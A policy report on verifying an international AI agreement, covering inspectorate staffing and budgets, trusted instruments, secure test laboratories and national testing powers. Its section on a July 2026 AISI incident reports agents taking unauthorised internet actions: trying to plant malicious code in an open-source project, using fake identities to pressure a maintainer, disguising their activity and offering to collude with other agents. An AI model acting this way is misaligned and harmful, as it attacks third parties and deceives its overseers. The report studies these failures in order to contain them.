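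Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but would be weaker than other ways to slow AI development, partly because developers could manipulate the perplexity figure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Any capability threshold gives developers a similar reason to make their models score low. Evaluators would need several different tests and the freedom to train the model further to check for abilities that the first results missed.

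Two models with the same overall score on a general measure like Epoch AI's may also perform very differently on biology or cyberattack tasks, so a security agreement would need separate limits for the abilities that worry its members. Each limit would need a test that evaluators from rival countries accept.

Capability thresholds also depend on knowing that a model exists. If a state conceals a training run, evaluators will never test the model. Inspectors would still have to account for the chips, and if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a 30-day training run that now takes 96,000 chips would take only about 450 after three years.

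## Recruiting inspectors and building test laboratories

An inspectorate that counts chips, reads power meters and tests models needs engineers who can tell a training run from a busy chatbot service, as well as diplomats who know inspection law. These professions seldom work together, and probably few people have both kinds of expertise.

| Function | Skills | Where such people work now | Main obstacle to hiring them |
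|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | Treaty law, negotiation, AI engineering | Foreign ministries, universities, AI companies | Few people know both law and AI |
| Collect declarations | Data-centre engineering, auditing | Cloud companies, accounting firms | Pay |
| Monitor | Intelligence analysis, power engineering, statistics | Intelligence services, grid operators | Security clearances |
| Inspect | Chip engineering, cybersecurity | Chipmakers, security firms | Ties to the inspected companies |
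| Evaluate models | Machine learning, cybersecurity, biology, chemistry | AI companies, AI security institutes, defence laboratories | Pay, company shares, clearances |
| Judge compliance | Statistics, treaty law, technical knowledge | Treaty bodies, governments | Nationality rules |
| Respond to breaches | Negotiation, sanctions law | Foreign and finance ministries | Loyalty to one government |

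### Why public bodies struggle to hire

The OPCW's *Inspector (P-3)*, a job notice from early 2026, offers about $105,000 a year. Candidates generally need an advanced degree and five years' experience. The salary may attract a good industrial chemist, but an engineer who builds training clusters can earn several times as much at an AI company, often partly in shares. Hiring is also slow. Applications closed on 22 February, and the expected starting date was 17 August, 25 weeks later.

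The OPCW's recruitment notice for inspectors lists four separate specialisms: analytical chemistry, production engineering, munitions, and health and safety. An AI inspectorate could also recruit by specialism, putting chip engineers, network specialists and model evaluators on one team.

The OPCW's inspectors start on two-year contracts, and professional staff must leave after seven years in total. A similar limit would help an AI inspectorate by regularly bringing in people who know current methods. But an AI inspector who has to leave will probably look for work at the companies being inspected, and might go easy on a future employer. The inspectorate could require recruits to sell their AI shares, and it could pay departing staff to wait six months before joining one of these companies. If a seventh of the staff left each year, the waiting period would add about 7% to the wage bill.

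Clearances are harder to deal with because governments control them. An American analyst cannot take US satellite intelligence to an international job, and a Chinese analyst would face the same kind of restriction. Even biologists who write tests for weapons knowledge may need their government's permission to discuss the questions. If the inspectorate accepted only people with a national clearance, each government could decide which of its citizens worked there.

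Nationality rules narrow the pool of candidates further. The chemical convention puts competence first in hiring but also asks the OPCW to recruit from as many regions as possible. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* counts professional staff by grade and nationality, so member states can see which nationalities are missing. Most people who have trained a frontier model work in the United States or China. Other countries would worry about an inspectorate staffed mainly by Americans and Chinese, but if it hired few of them, it would have to train its recruits to do the job.

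Treaty bodies already train many people. An OPCW progress report (2025) records that 11 new inspectors had completed their initial training. In 2024 the IAEA trained more than 300 officials from 97 states who keep the nuclear accounts its inspectors check. Recruits for AI inspections would need months inside working data centres as well as courses, so some companies would have to admit them before the treaty took effect.

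### What existing bodies have to spend

The three treaty organisations are small by AI industry standards, and the national AI bodies are even smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models under EU law.

| Body | Budget | People |
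|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | €171.4 million for verification (2026) | About 350 inspectors |
| OPCW | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (2026) | About 100 inspectors |
| CTBTO | About $130 million (2025) | Nearly 300 staff |
| UK AISI | About £66 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (fiscal 2024) | – |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 staff (2025) |

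The nuclear budget comes from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), and the inspector count comes from a news article, heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The OPCW's budget figures come from an OPCW decision (2025). The CTBTO and AISI published their own approximate figures, the Commission published the AI Office's staff number, and Congress set the American limit. The rows are only roughly comparable because an inspector count leaves out the analysts and technicians who support each visit.

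Funding for verification also tends to stay flat while the work grows. The IAEA's members chose a 2026 budget with no increase even for inflation, which took 3.8% a year off the original proposal. The EU supported the draft budget update for 2027 but warned that repeated flat budgets are cuts in real terms and would eventually affect the agency's work. Some members also pay late. The OPCW called on 32 member states to pay overdue contributions, and it has had to draw on reserves to cover cash shortfalls.

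An AI inspectorate could not work for long under a flat budget. If efficiency gains kept making dangerous training runs smaller, the number of chips to check could rise almost sixfold a year. The treaty would need a formula that increases funding with the number of declared chips and the size of the sample. Otherwise, the inspectors would have to ask the governments they inspect for more money every year.

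### A headcount for 200 data centres

Suppose a treaty covers 200 declared data centres holding 5 million chips. Inspectors are permanently stationed at the 20 largest and visit the other 180 every quarter to collect data from sealed recorders and check the equipment.

The most important input to the estimate below is the number of days a year an inspector can spend in the field. In 2024 the IAEA logged 14,777 days of field verification, or about 42 days for each of 350 inspectors. The rest of the year presumably goes to planning, travel, reports, training and leave. The estimate uses the 42-day figure for visiting inspectors, and its other inputs are assumptions.

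| Work | Assumptions | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to smaller sites | 180 sites, 4 visits a year, 3 inspectors for 3 days | 154 |
| Permanent presence at large sites | 20 sites, 2 inspectors on duty every day, 200 working days each | 73 |
| Challenge inspections | 10 a year, 10 inspectors for 5 days | 12 |
| Analysis of declarations and outside data | 1 analyst for every 10 sites | 20 |
| Alarm desk | 2 people on duty day and night, 1,600 hours each a year | 11 |
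| Instruments | 1 engineer for every 8 sites | 25 |
| Model testing | 30 models a year, 2 rounds, 8 evaluators for 20 days, 200 working days each | 48 |
| Law and negotiation | Fixed team | 20 |
| **Subtotal** | | **363** |
| Recruits in training | A seventh of staff replaced yearly, 6 months' training | 26 |
| Management, computing, security, translation | 30% of the subtotal | 109 |
| **Total** | | **498** |

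The inspectorate would therefore need about 500 people, including 239 inspectors. That is more than one inspector per site, whereas the IAEA has roughly one for every four of its 1,388 facilities and locations. The AI plan needs more inspectors per site because they would spend 36 days a year at even a smaller site, compared with an IAEA average of about 11.

The total changes a good deal with the inspection plan:

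- If visiting inspectors managed 80 field days a year instead of 42, the inspectorate would need about 390 people.
- With inspectors on duty around the clock at the 20 largest sites, it would need about 700.
- With monthly visits to the other 180 sites, it would need about 920.

Reliable recorders could therefore save hundreds of salaries. The IAEA already relies heavily on such equipment. It has 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities, and remote data links at 167.

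At first, inspectors can fit chip counting into these visits. A sample of 15,000 chips, enough to notice if 1,000 were missing from 5 million, is 75 per site. At five minutes per chip, one inspector could check them in about six hours. If as few as 170 missing chips became dangerous, the sample would rise to about 450 per site. Checking those would take nearly five of the nine inspector-days in each visit, leaving just over four for all other work.

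At $200,000 a person, including benefits and travel, 500 people would cost $100 million a year before equipment and computing. The 73 evaluators and instrument engineers are probably the hardest to hire. Paying each of them $400,000 more to make their salaries competitive would add $29 million a year, which major powers could afford. But governments would have to exempt these specialists from the usual international pay scale, and other staff would resent it.

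### Australia's two offices

Australia has both kinds of expertise that an AI inspectorate needs, but in separate offices. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 essay from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, describes them. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) oversees the country's duties under the nuclear, chemical and test-ban treaties, and develops verification methods with universities and government scientists.

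Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025, has expertise in AI models. Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, and its role is advisory, with no AI-specific law behind it. Anthropic has agreed with the government to take part in joint safety evaluations with the institute. Neither the institute nor the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) has an explicit mandate for AI verification, and nothing links the two bodies.

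The Lowy Institute recommends a research programme that ASNO and the AI institute would plan together and open to universities, start-ups and data-centre operators. ASNO would contribute its knowledge of how to negotiate access, protect secrets and work with an international inspectorate, and the AI institute would explain what inspectors should look for. The Lowy Institute doesn't propose that ASNO inspect AI sites.

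Australia could also provide test sites. It has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, and the government could support voluntary trials of monitoring equipment inside them. These trials could supply real data for research on power monitoring, where Kimpson and colleagues had to rely on simulated data. New buildings could include space and wiring for instruments.

#### Whether states without frontier laboratories are better verifiers

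The Lowy Institute also argues that Australia would make a more trustworthy verifier because it has no frontier AI company. A country that hosts one might be lenient with it, or use inspections to steal a rival's methods.

The 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test-ban treaty are a precedent. They required consensus, so one state could block the text. Australia, which has no nuclear weapons, took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

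The argument is right about commercial incentives but less convincing about political ones. Australia is a US ally and shares intelligence with Washington, so Beijing could reasonably fear that an Australian inspector's notes would be passed on. The Lowy Institute concedes that China and the United States would probably not trust Australia equally, and suggests that the country contribute to a multilateral body.

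Expertise is another limit, because a country without frontier laboratories has fewer people who have trained a frontier model. Its institute also depends on foreign companies for access. If Anthropic disliked a finding by Australia's institute, it could presumably become less helpful, unless a law or treaty guaranteed the access. A country that hosts data centres also has a financial interest in keeping their owners happy.

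Mixed teams could reduce these problems. An Australian might work with a specialist from a country closer to China, and both would sign the report. American and Chinese experts could train the inspectors and review their methods. The Argentine–Brazilian agency similarly employs inspectors from both countries, but this arrangement would bring in states that have less to lose from the result.

### Building equipment that rivals can trust

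Even if an inspector is neutral, the parties may distrust whoever built the inspector's instruments. A power meter, for example, could contain a hidden transmitter that leaks a company's secrets, or a hidden switch that makes forbidden training look permitted.

According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the agency's regular budget covers core work such as inspections, but new equipment and methods depend heavily on voluntary funding and help from member states. Encouragingly, the United States, China and Russia all have support programmes for this purpose, so rivals can evidently contribute to the same inspection system while their relations are poor. However, donors can influence which tools the agency gets first. The IAEA is looking for more predictable funding and new donors, including private companies.

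An AI inspectorate could start a similar programme before any treaty exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a US government project to build highly capable AI include a team dedicated to verification technology, which would also seek international cooperation on standards. Foreign engineers would need to join early, because China is unlikely to accept a finished American device on the assurance that it does nothing beyond verification.

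Joint design would let both sides examine the plans and software, but they would still have to check that the finished devices match the design. One method, familiar from research on verifying nuclear warheads, is random selection. The builder delivers a batch of identical devices, and the other side chooses some to install and some to take apart. If the builder had altered 10 devices in a batch of 100, opening 20 at random would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 20%. The method also fails if the examiners do not recognise a change inside a chip, so simple devices with few parts are preferable.

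### Secure test sites

Evaluators could begin in guarded rooms at developers' sites, but the inspectorate would eventually need its own laboratory. The laboratory would need computers powerful enough to run a frontier model, and it would have to hold secret test questions, some of them dangerous because they concern weapons. If developers had to bring their model weights there, it would become one of the world's most attractive targets for theft. Leaving the weights with the developer and sending in only the tests would reduce that risk, but inspectors would then have to rely more on the developer's machines.

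Treaty bodies already face physical threats. Demonstrators violently entered the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021, and the OPCW was still paying for security improvements four years later. For 2026 it set aside about €1.75 million for cybersecurity, physical security and keeping operations running in an emergency, and an AI laboratory with valuable model weights would need far more.

#### The July 2026 incident

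A test site also has to protect the outside world from the model. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) attacked real people and organisations during a test at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), researchers were comparing two simulated computer networks on which an agent had to solve a security challenge. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, they allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

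In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

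AISI's security team noticed the agents' unauthorised behaviour on 28 July, when a test machine sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been using a purpose-built system to monitor the agents.

The test's design contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need the instruction. Neither mistake fully explains the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

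AISI's later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. When AISI first reported the incident, it could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI also could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because it had seen only a few cases under very specific conditions. A testing body therefore has to contain a model without relying on the model to restrain itself.

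A testing body must first control network access. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building finer controls. A laboratory could keep local copies of the software that agents need and build imitation websites for them. Tests would then be somewhat less realistic, and a model that could succeed only with the real internet might look weaker than it is. Evaluators would have to report that limit with the score.

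They must also check that the controls work. Anthropic reports four other incidents in tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. For the most dangerous tests, someone outside the evaluation team should try to reach the internet from the test machine before the model starts.

AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block forbidden actions during a test, along with checks that each task has a permitted solution. An international laboratory would also need a rule on whom to tell when containment fails. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the attacked project, and planned an outside review by METR. If an agent in a treaty laboratory attacked a company in a member state, that state might suspect that the inspectorate or a rival had ordered the attack. The laboratory would have to preserve its records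 and give the affected state's experts prompt access to them.

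## Giving national bodies the power to test AI models

An international laboratory can test only the models it receives, so every member would need a national authority with legal powers over its own developers. The most important powers are to demand information, require tests before release, enter premises, stop a release and impose fines.

CAISI and AISI, the American and British testing bodies, have none of these powers. The table compares them with the European Commission's AI Office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator.

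| Power | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) | CAC (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Require tests before release | No | No | Developers must run their own | Yes, for services open to the public |
| Enter premises | No | No | No explicit right for models | Yes |
| Stop a release | No, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | No | Yes | Yes |
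| Fine | No | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Legal basis | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | AI Act, Articles 91–93 and 101 | 2023 measures on generative AI, and older internet laws |

### The United States

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. Its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. CAISI can test a model without an agreement if the developer publishes its weights, as it did in 2025 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American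 models it tested.

*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the leading role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). The order requires officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The officials only have to consult NIST.

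Under Trump's executive order on AI, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the scheme as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

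The leading companies accepted a detailed version of the scheme at the White House in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish it, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since publishing a test of cyberattack skills could help attackers and let developers train for it. But an international agreement could not use a secret threshold, because other governments could not tell whether American officials were applying it.

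#### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government forced two models off the market. Another company had claimed it could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models but failed, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter imposing export controls.

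The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

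Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A 2018 statute allows interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations let the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, considers this use of both powers unprecedented. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that authority now. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

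The letter shows that the US government can stop a model within hours. But the legal basis is doubtful, and officials did not have to test anything first. Export controls give the government no right to demand a model for testing, and they might not apply to a release limited to Americans.

#### Orders and statutes

An executive order is also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order used a defence production law to make developers report their safety tests. President Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the June 2026 order but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). A foreign government would have little reason to rely on a testing system that the next president could abolish by order.

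Some American states have gone further than the federal government. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not let state officials test models. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would create national rules and temporarily override some state laws.

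### The European Union

Outside China, the EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. Under its AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

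The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from developers. Article 92 lets its AI Office test a model if this information does not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and ask for access to source code.

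Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, *The National Law Review* reported that month. However, models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

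The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, so they are largely unproven. Until then it had relied mainly on a voluntary code of practice, under which developers send it a safety report around the time they release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

The AI Act has several gaps as a basis for verifying a security agreement. A developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the office may start testing it after millions of people are already using it. The articles on general-purpose models do not give officials a right to enter a laboratory or data centre. An older regulation lets European product inspectors make unannounced visits, but it covers products on sale, not the training of models. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which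 is probably the AI other states would most want to check.

### China

China is the only one of the four to require official clearance before release. Measures issued by the CAC and six other agencies in 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. By the end of 2024, companies had registered 302 services.

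Chinese regulators can make a company explain its training data and algorithms, order it to correct a fault and suspend the service. Under rules from 2018, cyberspace officials and the police can also inspect the premises of online services that can influence public opinion. China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws set the fines. Since January 2026, a company can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million, for the most serious breaches of the cybersecurity law. This is much smaller than the EU's maximum fine, but losing permission to operate would cost a large company much more.

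The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were using these powers to test companies' models with large batches of questions. An employee of one company said a team from the regulator worked in its conference room. The company failed the first time, was not clearly told why, and passed after several months.

Most of the tests check what a chatbot says. A national standard lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy breaches. Companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. A model could pass these tests and still be able to help a skilled attacker break into a power grid.

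The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company or institute develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a military training run would need no registration. Chinese officials already enter companies and test models, but China would have to change both what they test for and which models the law covers before they could verify a limit on dangerous capabilities.

### Britain's loss of access in September 2026

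AISI is part of a British government department, and no statute gives it power over developers. Since its creation in 2023, leading companies have let it test many of their models before release. In September 2026, two of these companies came under pressure from their own government to stop allowing the tests.

Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The company said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test these either, and counted withholding Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

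On 24 September, Politico explained why. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this the next day. A senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official also defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

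The security argument has some merit. A model that finds unknown software flaws endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and each additional organisation with access raises the chance of a leak. But AISI belongs to a close ally and has years of experience testing such models. A delay also denies Britain the same opportunity to fix its own systems.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. Reuters' account, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Trump's representatives and the two companies had not responded to Reuters at that point, so the public evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request.

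Britain lost access for at least several weeks, and no one is publicly known to have broken a law or a contract. Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world, but even with money and skilled staff, it had no right to access a model. It relied on voluntary access, which worked while the developers' own government did not object.

#### What a statute would have changed

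If Parliament had required developers to give AISI 30 days with any frontier model before releasing it in Britain, with fines for refusal, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to choose between a White House request and a legal duty. They could have told Washington that British law bound them, and British ministers could have gone to court to enforce it. Both companies have offices in London, so a fine would have had a practical effect.

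The law would have made less difference to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations, so a duty triggered by a British release would not have applied. To cover such models, Parliament would have to apply the duty to any developer with a presence in Britain, or to any model above a certain capability. Developers would object that Britain was regulating work done entirely in California.

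A British statute could not have overridden American law either. If the companies had cited their duty under it, the Commerce Department could have sent them a letter like the one of 12 June and treated AISI's access as an export. A developer that obeyed the British statute would then have risked punishment in America, where it keeps its data centres and most of its staff. It would probably have complied with the American order and delayed its British launch.

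Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the Americans took 30 days and then the British took another 30, a model would wait 60 days, and a company might skip the smaller market. Testing at the same time would halve the delay but requires the two governments to agree. An international agreement should therefore oblige the developer's home state to permit foreign testing, since the state hosting the testing laboratory cannot secure that permission alone.

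#### Where British legislation stands

The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly delayed a bill. In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support. In September 2026, under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, AISI still relied on developers to give it access voluntarily.

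Parliament could model AISI's powers on the Online Safety Act of 2023, which lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information, inspect premises and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. However, developers might become less open with AISI's researchers if what they shared could lead to a fine. One solution would be to leave the testing with AISI and give the power to punish to a separate regulator.

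### The White House accord

Four days after the British official confirmed the American request, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

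Each company agreed to take four voluntary steps:

1. Adopt internal controls on its models.
2. Form an internal team to monitor model safety.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work.
4. Set up a committee of its board of directors to review the results.

The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This was a response to cases earlier that year in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems.

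The accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories did accept that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense. Some were already doing part of what they promised, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

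The original text also had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
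| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But the accord sets no date for the audit itself, so a company could hire a firm on 31 December and receive its findings years later. The promise about the board is also weak, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House's wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

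#### The promised oversight committee

When he announced the accord, Trump suggested that about ten people would form a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". Within days he instead created a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies Clayton as its head. The three vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, are also officials. The ten-person committee had not appeared by early December.

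Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, only 12 days after the companies' deadline for minimum standards, so the task force may have to reach its conclusions before any auditor has finished.

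Members of the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that they did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will lead a working group on the accord, and Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other incidents.

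The task force had already told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated", but they cited no statute that would let them punish a company for either.

#### Mandatory review in Congress

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known Senate proposal for mandatory review in September 2025. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request, including model weights. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

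Congress had not passed this or any other review requirement when the companies signed the accord a year later. Duball described Congress as at an impasse and noted that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

### Whether companies can regulate themselves

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know their models best and can change their safety practices faster than Congress can amend a law. Trump made a similar argument when he said how hard it would be for an outsider to get into such complex models. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,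 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered.

Companies also have reasons to watch their competitors. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump's prediction that the companies would be "policing each other". In June, one company's warning to officials had already led to the restrictions on Anthropic. But that company may also have gained customers from its rival's shutdown, so officials would have to check such reports independently.

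Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, makes the most developed version of the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the six companies to set safety standards through an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw FINRA when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

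Nguyen attaches conditions because, he argues, nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and judge their own results. He would add members from hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups, who could complain publicly or to a government overseer when the companies rejected their advice. A national laboratory would help decide what to measure, and allied bodies such as AISI could comment through a forum.

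These are sensible conditions, but FINRA's authority also comes from a statute. American law requires most stockbrokers to join it, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, and FINRA can fine members or bar them from the industry. By contrast, an AI company could leave a voluntary body and keep training and selling models. FINRA is therefore better evidence for self-regulation backed by law than for the accord.

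Critics doubt that companies will put safety first while racing one another. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told reporters that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the report is accurate, some staff had already seen the problem, and another internal team would help only if managers had to listen to it.

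The external auditors are supposed to solve this, but each company chooses and pays its own. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same temptation, so American law sets standards for them and a public board inspects their work. The accord provides no such board and no common standard for readers to compare companies' audits.

Self-regulation may still be useful while Congress does nothing, because it can produce tests, incident reports and experienced auditors that a later law could use. It is a poor basis for an international agreement, though. If the US government promised China that no American company would exceed a limit, it would have to be able to stop one that did, but the accord lets any of the six companies withdraw.

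### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best recent example of what a private evaluator can learn with a company's consent. METR had no legal power to demand Anthropic's internal data, so it negotiated access.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Someone who could only use the finished models might notice the faster progress, but would find it much harder to tell whether it came from AI assistance, more chips or a larger staff.

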